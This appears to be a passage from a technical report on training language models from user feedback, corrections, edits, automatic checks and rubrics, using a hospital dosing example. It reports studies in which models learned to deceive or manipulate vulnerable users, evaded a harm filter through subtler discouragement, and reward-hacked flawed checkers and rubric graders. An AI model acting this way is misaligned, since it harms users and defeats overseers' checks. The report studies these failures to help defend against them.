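The model learned to identify gullible users even when the notes about them differed from other users' notes only in whether the person liked red or blue. It learned this faster than when the notes described gullibility. In another test, half the users were vulnerable, but their opening messages were no different from anyone else's, so the model had to identify them from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

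The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the filter stopped the lies, but the model learned the less obvious tactic of discouraging users from booking. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors. Composer similarly learned to ask needless questions when a penalty covered only some kinds of failure.

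Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful models. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The added safety examples made models look better on these tests without making them much safer.

This experiment shows that training can produce harmful behaviour under conditions chosen to produce it. The booking tool failed every time, and the simulated users, who followed a prompt, were more uniform than real ones. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful, but Williams and colleagues had no real users. They cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from people, but flaws in its training setup weaken that support. Nothing published by OpenAI or Cursor shows that their models singled out vulnerable users. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's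 weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random test group of 10,000 users would include about seven of them.

### What frequent updates require

Continual updating is reasonable if users can see whether the model succeeded, if they react before the next release, if someone tests the model by a standard other than users' approval, and if the developer can restore an earlier version. The two products met these conditions to very different degrees.

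| Condition | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Composer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users can see the outcome | Often not, especially with personal advice | Usually, but not hidden flaws in the code |
| Reactions arrive in time | Clicks did, but harm could come much later | Mostly within an hour |
| Independent tests | None for sycophancy, and testers' doubts did not stop the release | The company's own benchmarks, plus monitoring |
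| Ability to go back | Yes, in about 24 hours, but to another flattering version | Not described |

The first two conditions depend on the task, so better engineering can't do much about them. The hospital might therefore update the wording of its explanations often but should change its dosing advice slowly.

Independent tests are harder to maintain when releases are frequent. Suppose each new version is 0.2 percentage points worse than the last on a test of 500 tasks, of which the model completes about 60%. The standard error of one result is 2.2 points, so comparing a version with the one before it would not reveal the decline. At one release every five hours, the model would be almost 7 points worse after a week. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed one from weeks earlier.

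Average scores aren't enough either. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, because a general test may never include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The developer could also report results separately for people who seem distressed, and track simple habits such as how often the model asks a question or declines to act. Cursor caught its second exploit by charting this kind of behaviour. Someone must also have the authority to stop a release when these checks reveal problems despite good A/B test results, as OpenAI now says its process allows.

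Before rolling back to an old version, the developer should test it for the fault that made the new one unacceptable. Such a test might have shown OpenAI that its March version also flattered users. The developer should also remove users' reactions to the faulty version from the training data, or the next update may have the same fault.

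## Learning from written corrections and edits

When a pharmacist corrects a model's answer about an antibiotic by writing "twelve hours, because the kidneys clear it slowly", or edits the dosing interval herself, she shows the developer what to change. A thumbs-down on the same 200-word answer doesn't identify which words were wrong. A preference label has the same limit, and training on it lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including its correct sentences. Developers can store corrections in a memory or use them to train a reward model, as earlier sections described, but they can also train the policy on them directly.

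### Revise, select and imitate

An early recipe comes from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*:

1. A person comments on the model's first answer.
2. A model writes revisions that take the comment into account. Another language model helps select the good ones by answering whether the new text incorporates the feedback.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original model to produce the selected revision from the question alone, without the comment.

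The developer can then repeat the steps with the improved model. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent version, which uses reinforcement learning to bring the model's first attempts closer to the answers it gives after a critique.

Step 2 checks whether a revision follows the comment, but not whether the comment is right. The mathematical justification for the recipe also assumes that the feedback is informative and high-quality.

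Fine-tuning on whole revisions can also teach changes that nobody asked for. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a model correcting one fact may also alter the order, detail or style of the text. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on revisions based on real users' messages, its score for following instructions fell from 82.6% to 81.8%.

### Comparing an answer with and without the next message

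The self-distillation method mentioned earlier, from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, does not use a revision. It trains the model to respond as it would if it had already seen the user's next message.

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's answer and $o$ the user's next message. The software calculates the probability of each token in $y$ twice, first from $x$ alone and then with $o$ added to the prompt as guidance. The second calculation uses the same model, which the paper calls the hindsight policy. The signal for token $i$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

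$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." To use invented probabilities, suppose that adding the complaint to the prompt lowers the probability of the comma after YES from 0.30 to 0.03. The comma's signal is then $\log(0.03/0.30)$, or about $-2.3$. If the probability of YES rises from 0.60 to 0.66, its signal is about $+0.1$. One complaint can therefore penalise the unwanted explanation without penalising the correct answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have penalised both.

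Training treats each $A_i$ as a fixed number and changes the weights $\theta$ by a small step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

This makes the model less likely to add the comma the next time someone asks for one word, and so more likely to end its answer there. On average, the step equals one that reduces the KL divergence between the policy and its hindsight version. The method needs no reward model, preference labels or newly written answers.

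Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 messages from 14,000 real conversations, which other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check. The hard prompts cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

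| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret users' messages less reliably. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers in the conversations, which older GPT models had written, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers.

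Li and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran the same method as a comparison for their own. Both of their models fell below their starting scores on all four tests. Qwen3-8B, for example, dropped from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval. This may be partly because they used a different selection of conversations, trained only a small set of added weights, and had less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Even so, most of the improvements in the table are small enough that a developer should reproduce them before relying on them. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also found only modest gains when the extra information was a software environment's response to an agent's action.

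Cursor also used written hints to train Composer 2.5. When the model made an incorrect tool call in simulated training, the developers added text suggesting better calls and used the resulting output to teach the model, according to the newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. These hints are safer to train on than most users' messages because the developers know which tools exist.

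### Why a critique should follow the answer's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a model learned more when given a critique of its own attempt than when given a complete correct solution.

One experiment compared three ways of training Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems. The first was reinforcement learning, with each answer marked right or wrong. The other two used self-distillation, with either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique as the extra information. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques. Each trained model then attempted each of 30 test problems 12 times.

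| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The token-level signals suggest why. A reference solution usually differs from the model's attempt in route, notation and wording. When the model is given that solution, it assigns lower probabilities to nearly all of its own tokens, even in a fully correct attempt, so the signal mixes mistakes with differences of style. When the model is given the critique instead, the probabilities fall sharply around the faulty step and rise in the correct steps before it.

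The wording of the critique also matters. When the critic quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the model tended to copy the quotation, so training reinforced the mistake. When the critic wrote only that a solution was correct, without repeating it, the model shifted towards other wordings and the training signal penalised correct work. The critique worked when it repeated the correct steps, replaced the first wrong one without quoting it and continued from there. For the pharmacist, this would mean keeping the assistant's correct sentences and writing "every twelve hours" where it had "every eight hours", rather than adding a note that eight hours was wrong.

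The test set has only 30 problems, so the difference between 86.7% and 90.0% is one problem, and the gap in the middle column is four. Kara and Ersoy also report each method's best result from any point in training, chosen on those same 30 problems. The critic was given the reference solution, and the researchers used only problems it could solve, so its critiques were unusually reliable. When the model's attempt was too poor to build on, the critic wrote a whole new solution and the advantage disappeared.

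*HINT-SD* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that take many steps. It gives feedback only on the steps that contributed to a failure, which made training more effective and more efficient.

### How far one correction should reach

Even when a model applies a correction in the right place, it can generalize it too broadly, as with the earlier request for a vegan recipe. Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, therefore divides each message into separate points before training. For each point, it then checks whether every fully valid answer to the original question would have to satisfy it.

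| Point in the message (invented examples) | Role | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| "This patient's kidney result means twelve hours", when the question included the result | Fix: every valid answer must do this | Changes its default answers |
| "Put the dose in the first line" | Spec: compatible, but a valid answer could omit it | Applies only where it fits |
| "Now draft the ward's holiday rota" | Null: nothing to learn about this question | None |

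If the question did not include the kidney result, twelve hours should not count as a Fix, because nothing in the question required it. Under SLIFT's instructions, a user's later mention of a point is not evidence that the original task required it. This rule could stop a correction for one patient from changing the dose for patients with healthy kidneys.

SLIFT trains two small sets of added weights. The first learns the Fixes through self-distillation, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The second learns from the Specs when to leave an answer alone and when to suggest a change, using only the question and the answer, without the user's message. If it suggests a change, the model revises its answer once.

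Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points it found in real users' messages as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. A method that applies whole messages to the model's default behaviour would therefore generalise many requests that suit only one conversation.

Training on real messages with SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6% to 86.4% on IFEval and from 44.5% to 47.7% on AlpacaEval. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral3 rose from 65.9% to 69.7% on IFEval and from 63.8% to 66.4% on AlpacaEval. Knowledge scores barely changed. When the researchers trained Specs into Qwen3-8B's default behaviour along with the Fixes, its IFEval score was only 82.9%, almost no better than before training. Without examples of when to leave an answer alone, the score fell to 72.2%.

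In another of their tests, with feedback from simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. But a judge model rated the first piece of feedback fully usable in 97% of the simulated tasks and 50% of the real ones, so gains from simulated users probably overstate what a developer can expect from real users.

SLIFT also relies on the original model to decide which points are Fixes. Another language model agreed with 84% of the original model's Fix labels on real messages, but this check covers the role of a point and doesn't verify the facts against an outside source. The original model might discard the pharmacist's true correction as a Null if it contradicts what the model learned about the drug, or accept a false correction as a Fix because it sounds familiar.

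### Learning from edits

Suppose the pharmacist corrects the dosing interval in the assistant's answer before sending it to the ward, but leaves a clumsy sentence because she is busy. The edited answer is better than the original but still flawed, so the developer should not train the model to imitate all of it.

Coactive learning requires only that the edit improves the text. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) treat the edited text $\bar{y}$ as preferred to the original $y$ and train on this pair with DPO. If the user changes nothing, there is no pair to learn from.

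A pair consisting of the original answer and the pharmacist's edited version is more informative than a pair of separate answers. The two versions are identical up to the first edit, so the shared text before it cancels out of the DPO loss and the training signal starts at that edit.

To analyse how good edits need to be, the paper compares each edit's improvement with the largest one possible. If $R$ is the true value of a text and $y^*$ the best possible answer, an edit satisfies

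$$R(\bar{y}) - R(y) \ge \alpha\,\big[R(y^*) - R(y)\big] - \xi.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the possible improvement that edits achieve, and $\xi$ is an allowance for edits that fall short of it. If an answer is worth 4, the best answer 10 and the edited one 5.5, the edit achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. Tucker and colleagues prove that the average gap between the model's answers and the best ones is at most

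$$\frac{\text{average } \xi + \text{average loss of the preference learner}}{\alpha}.$$

Small improvements are therefore enough in principle, provided that the preference learner's loss shrinks over time. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the limit.

The experiments used a 124-million-parameter model for film reviews, a 7-billion-parameter one for summaries and a 13-billion-parameter one for an assistant. An expert language model simulated all the users. In some runs, the expert model rewrote only the last few tokens of each text, and rewriting as few as five was enough for the summaries to improve.

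In the main comparison, the simulated user instead replaced the whole answer with a better one, usually better by as little as possible. GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained on these replacements to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained on ordinary comparisons. For the assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. Part of this advantage may come from the expert's text, because the ordinary comparisons used only answers written by the model being trained.

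The models also learned when many of the preferences were wrong. Late in training, the share of replacements that were worse than the original rose above 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant, yet the win rates were almost the same as without these errors. In the film-review test, the model still improved when about 40% of the preferences were wrong.

These errors were mild, though. In the two larger tests, they occurred when the expert could not beat the model's answer and the simulated user supplied the expert's best attempt. The pharmacist's mistake would be much worse. Suppose she changes a correct answer worth 10 into one worth 2, which requires a $\xi$ of at least 8. If one edit in ten is this bad and the rest are sound, the average $\xi$ is 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.25$, these mistakes alone add 3.2 points to the limit on the average gap. The real loss could be smaller, but the proof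 no longer guarantees good answers.

### When the correction is false

All of these methods can teach a false correction as readily as a true one. Suppose the assistant correctly proposes eight hours, but the pharmacist misreads the laboratory result and replies that it should be twelve. If her message lowers the probability of "eight" from 0.90 to 0.09, self-distillation produces a signal of $-2.3$, the same as for the unwanted comma. In the sycophancy tests described earlier, some models abandoned correct answers under much weaker pressure. Self-distillation could make such a concession permanent and extend it to other patients.

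A model that weighed her message properly would change its confidence less. In the earlier calculation, a correction from someone who is right 90% of the time lowered a justified confidence of 95% to 68%, which would give a signal of only $-0.33$. But Kleine Buening and colleagues recalculate the hindsight probabilities with the newest version of the model. If training fully matched the model to those probabilities and then reused the same message, the probability of eight hours would fall from 68% to 19%, because one opinion would be counted twice. Their actual training takes small steps and goes through the data only twice, so the effect should be weaker.

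Kara and Ersoy use a frozen copy of the original model to calculate the hindsight probabilities, as do Li and colleagues. Repeated training would then stop at 68%. With SLIFT's penalty for moving away from the original model, it would stop at about 81%. A frozen copy doesn't help if the original model gives way completely the first time.

The published tests cover irrelevant messages better than false ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined cases where the user changed the subject, such as asking for $27 \times 4$ after receiving a draft email. The signals were close to zero but sometimes slightly positive, as if the user had mildly approved of the draft by moving on. They also trained Qwen3-8B on random conversations instead of selected ones. Its AlpacaEval score still rose, from 49.3 to 50.7, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

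They did not test false corrections, and they acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. In another experiment, a simulated user's taste in writing style reversed after 250 messages, and the model quickly learned the opposite style. This is useful for a user who changes her mind, but it also means a persistent user could steer the model. The judge in that experiment scored only style and was told to ignore factual accuracy.

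Evidence on wrong feedback is mostly indirect. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Byeon and colleagues in which tutors weaker in a subject were more likely to turn a correct first attempt into a wrong one. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), roughly a third of the hints a model wrote about its own attempts were wrong or empty. The paper still reports an improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, but a small one for a 4-billion-parameter model on two customer-service tests. Neither result shows what happens when a model trains on an expert's confident, plausible mistake.

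The risk is smaller for complaints about ignored instructions, because the user who asked for YES or NO knows best what she wanted. A second pharmacist needs to review corrections that change a dose, just as one must review stored corrections before retraining.

Before using one of these methods, the hospital could also test how much harm false corrections would do. It would take cases the assistant is known to answer correctly, write false corrections in the pharmacists' usual style, and train a separate copy of the model on them. If the copy then gives wrong doses for new patients, or for the same patients when the questions are reworded, the method is not safe to use on unchecked corrections. The hospital could train a second copy on true corrections of cases the assistant gets wrong, to see whether the model improves enough to justify the work of checking corrections.

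## Rubrics, written principles and automatic checks in place of preference labels

A pharmacist would soon run out of time checking every correction, but she could write down once what a correct answer must contain and have software apply that standard to as many answers as training needs. Grading may require no judgement, as when a program compares a number with a known answer, or considerable judgement, as when a language model decides which of two answers is less harmful. Either way, the software repeats any mistake in the standard in every answer it grades.

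### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential reasoning model trained this way. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code against test cases. The reward for using the right format counted as much as the reward for a correct answer. The developers deliberately used no learned reward model for these tasks.

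Training usually compares several answers to the same question. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and a common algorithm called GRPO converts this into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets $+1.73$ and each failing one gets $-0.58$. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

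Automatic checks suit mathematics and code because the developer can decide in advance what counts as correct, and checking an answer takes almost no effort. A program could compare the hospital assistant's proposed dosing interval with a dosing table if it had the patient's kidney results. But it could not check whether the explanation was clear or whether the assistant should have asked about allergies. Even in mathematics, checking the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

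Automatic checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers tend to reject correct ones, for example because "0.5" does not match "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Unit tests tend to accept incorrect code. Another study used tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. For 28.5% of them, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

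If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With error rates of 20% and 10%, $J$ is 0.7. When both rates equal $\varepsilon$, $J$ is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, the same quantity that appears in robust DPO. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors should mostly slow training. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors, but another model collapsed at 30%.

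Errors with a pattern are more dangerous because the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When the keyword triggered the error only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

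The pharmacist's mistake would also have a pattern. Suppose the dosing interval should change to twelve hours when kidney function falls below 30, but she enters 60 in the table. The program will then reward underdosing every patient whose kidney function is between 30 and 60, and the reward will rise normally as the assistant learns the wrong rule. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during this kind of training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Someone has to audit correctness separately.

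### From an expert's criteria to a reward

A rubric allows for answers that no program can check. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall earns 0.9. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward. In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall but makes a low score harder to trace to a particular fault.

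Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% after training with physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. It scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written by a model without reference answers, and 23.9% when training used a simple 1-to-10 rating with no rubric. Expert knowledge therefore helped, but experts did not have to write the criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded answers in training and in the paper's main evaluation, so some of the gains may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly.

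That worry is justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Three stronger models checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. The pharmacist should therefore write "recommends twelve hours" and "recommends a repeat kidney test" as separate criteria, because a careless grader may give full credit for the kidney test alone if they are combined.

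### A high score for an unsafe answer

Suppose the pharmacist writes the rubric below for a patient who needs 1 gram every twelve hours. The point values are invented. An answer's score is its total points divided by the 36 available, and harmful statements subtract points. The first answer gives only the dose and the reason. The second is thorough but proposes a dose every eight hours. The third is thorough and proposes a dose every twelve hours, but also tells the patient to take two doses together after missing one.

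| Criterion | Points | Short and correct | Thorough, wrong interval | Thorough, bad advice on missed doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes 1 gram every twelve hours | +8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Says that the kidneys clear the drug slowly | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommends repeating the kidney test | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Lists side effects to report | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks about allergies | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
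| Gives the dose in the first line | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposes every eight hours | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **50%** | **56%** | **100%** |

The answer with the wrong interval scores higher than the short correct one because the extras count for more than the dose. The pharmacist could prevent this by penalizing a wrong dose more heavily or by giving any answer that contains one a score of zero. PhysicianBench, a test of agents that work with patient records, has a strict rule of this kind. An agent succeeds only if it passes both the automatic checks of the record and the rubric (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

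The third answer is harder to catch because nobody wrote a criterion about missed doses. It gets full marks even though doubling the dose is risky for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, and no change to the existing points would lower its score.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem even with the better grader. With the rubrics, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions, but without them the same judges preferred the original's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, probably because a rubric's author can list what an answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. The study used only language models as judges and ran each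 training setup once.

Some remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits random criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Dropping criteria does not help when the rubric lacks a needed criterion, such as one about missed doses. A repair could add it, but only if a person or a model identifies the gap.

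### HealthBench and its grader

The largest medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built to test models rather than to train them. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 mostly synthetic conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*).

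The grader is GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI asked physicians whether particular answers met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyse the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

The measure of agreement is macro-F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", it calculates

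$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the cases in which the grader correctly gives that verdict, $FP$ those in which it gives the verdict wrongly and $FN$ those in which it wrongly withholds it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. In a sample of 3,000 judgements, Agnoli and colleagues found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another.

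*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports a less favourable result. On 52 of the original conversations, its graders' agreement with HealthBench's physicians was 0.667 to 0.674 on a similar measure, below the physicians' agreement with one another (0.728). Even a grader that does as well as a second physician can be a risky source of rewards, because its biases affect every answer it grades.

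Better-written criteria may not make physicians agree much more often. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained less than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. For the hospital, adding the kidney results to the question may therefore reduce disagreement more than rewording the rubric.

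An average score can also hide dangerous answers. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. When the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. A developer should report that rate separately from the average.

### One hundred expert judgements for a search assistant

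An October 2026 study from the investment company Vanguard tests how far a very small amount of expert judgement can go. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. The method has four steps:

1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain what makes each one good or bad.
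2. The developers turn the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's meaning (0.35), naming the important people, places and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. They check that a grading model using these criteria ranks queries as the experts did.
4. Training combines the grader's score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

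The grader scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A query that scores 2 on everything except specificity, where it scores 1, gets $0.35 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.875$. These finer scores help because GRPO gets no training signal when all eight attempts at a question receive the same reward. Rewards differed between attempts on about 44% of questions with the combined reward, compared with 6.5% with a hit-or-miss reward.

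The search placed the answer in its top three results for 74.0% of questions after training with the rubric, compared with 68.0% after training with the hit-or-miss reward, which is the basis for the paper's claim of an improvement of up to 6%. But searching with the user's original question, without rewriting it, already achieved 71.9%, so the practical gain was about 2 points. The comparison between the two rewards also favours the rubric, because only rubric training replaced questions on which all attempts scored the same.

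The paper is about financial services, but its experiment used questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, and general criteria that the researchers would replace in a specialist field. They do not report how closely the grader agreed with the experts. The study supports combining a rubric with an automatic measure, but it provides little evidence on whether 100 judgements can capture a financial adviser's or a pharmacist's expertise.

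A mistake in the expert judgements could affect many scores. Training covered 79,000 questions with eight attempts each, so 100 expert judgements governed about 632,000 scores, or more than 6,000 each. In Ye and Benton's cheapest fine-tuning setting for stories, the figure was about 21. Bansal and colleagues warn that the trained model can pick up experts' blind spots through the rubric.

### Principles that a model applies to itself

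Some standards are too general for a checklist, such as not helping one person to harm another. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced a method in which people write a short list of principles and a model does the judging:

1. A model that people's feedback has already made helpful answers a request, criticises its answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times.
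2. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
3. A model compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better.
4. These choices replace people's preference labels in the standard pipeline.

People still provided labels for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. Crowd workers judged the resulting model at least as good as one trained with human labels for harm. Rewritten answers were less harmful when a critique was written first than when the answers were rewritten directly.

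Suppose the hospital adopts the principle "Prefer the answer less likely to harm the patient." The grading model must then decide which dose is harmful. If it wrongly treats eight hours as safe for patients with weak kidneys, it will choose the wrong answer every time, even though it is following the principle. A pharmacist who reviews the principles won't find the mistake, because it is in what the grading model has learned about the drug. If the policy and the grading model are versions of the same model, the policy probably shares the mistake, so its self-criticism won't reveal it either.

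Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to this method and describe a shift in recent research from one fixed set of principles to criteria for each question. Gunjal and colleagues' results help explain the shift. A general list, with items such as "the response is concise", worked less well than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required. Principles still suit behavior that should be the same everywhere, such as admitting that the kidney results are missing.

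### Whether a written standard is easier to correct

A mistake in a written standard affects all of training, but people can find and correct it more easily than the same mistake in preference labels. Suppose the pharmacist's wrong threshold of 60 has influenced 2,000 preference labels. Each label looks plausible alone, and reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. If she had instead written "below 60, every twelve hours", a colleague who knows the right threshold could find the mistake in a minute. The developer could then change one number and grade every answer again. Bansal and colleagues add that a low rubric score, unlike a reward model's single number, can be traced to a particular criterion.

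This reply is convincing for a short standard that covers many questions, but weaker when every question has its own rubric. Reading HealthBench's 48,562 criteria at one minute each would take about 800 hours. A colleague who learned from the same dosing chart would also approve the wrong threshold, and even a careful reader may not notice that a criterion is missing. Correcting the text also doesn't correct a model already trained on it.

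The hospital can limit these risks by using each method for the part of the answer it handles best. A program can check the interval against a dosing table that two pharmacists have approved, and give any answer with the wrong interval a reward of zero. The hospital can then use a rubric to grade the explanation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one study in which combining automatic checks and rubrics worked better than using either alone.

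Neither the program nor the rubric would catch the advice to double a missed dose. To find such errors, a pharmacist should judge a random sample of the highest-scoring answers without looking at the rubric. If 2% of the highest-scoring answers are unsafe, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. At 15 minutes per answer, the review would take about 38 hours and cost about $4,200 at the $111 hourly rate used earlier. Each unsafe answer she finds can become a new rubric criterion before the next round of training.
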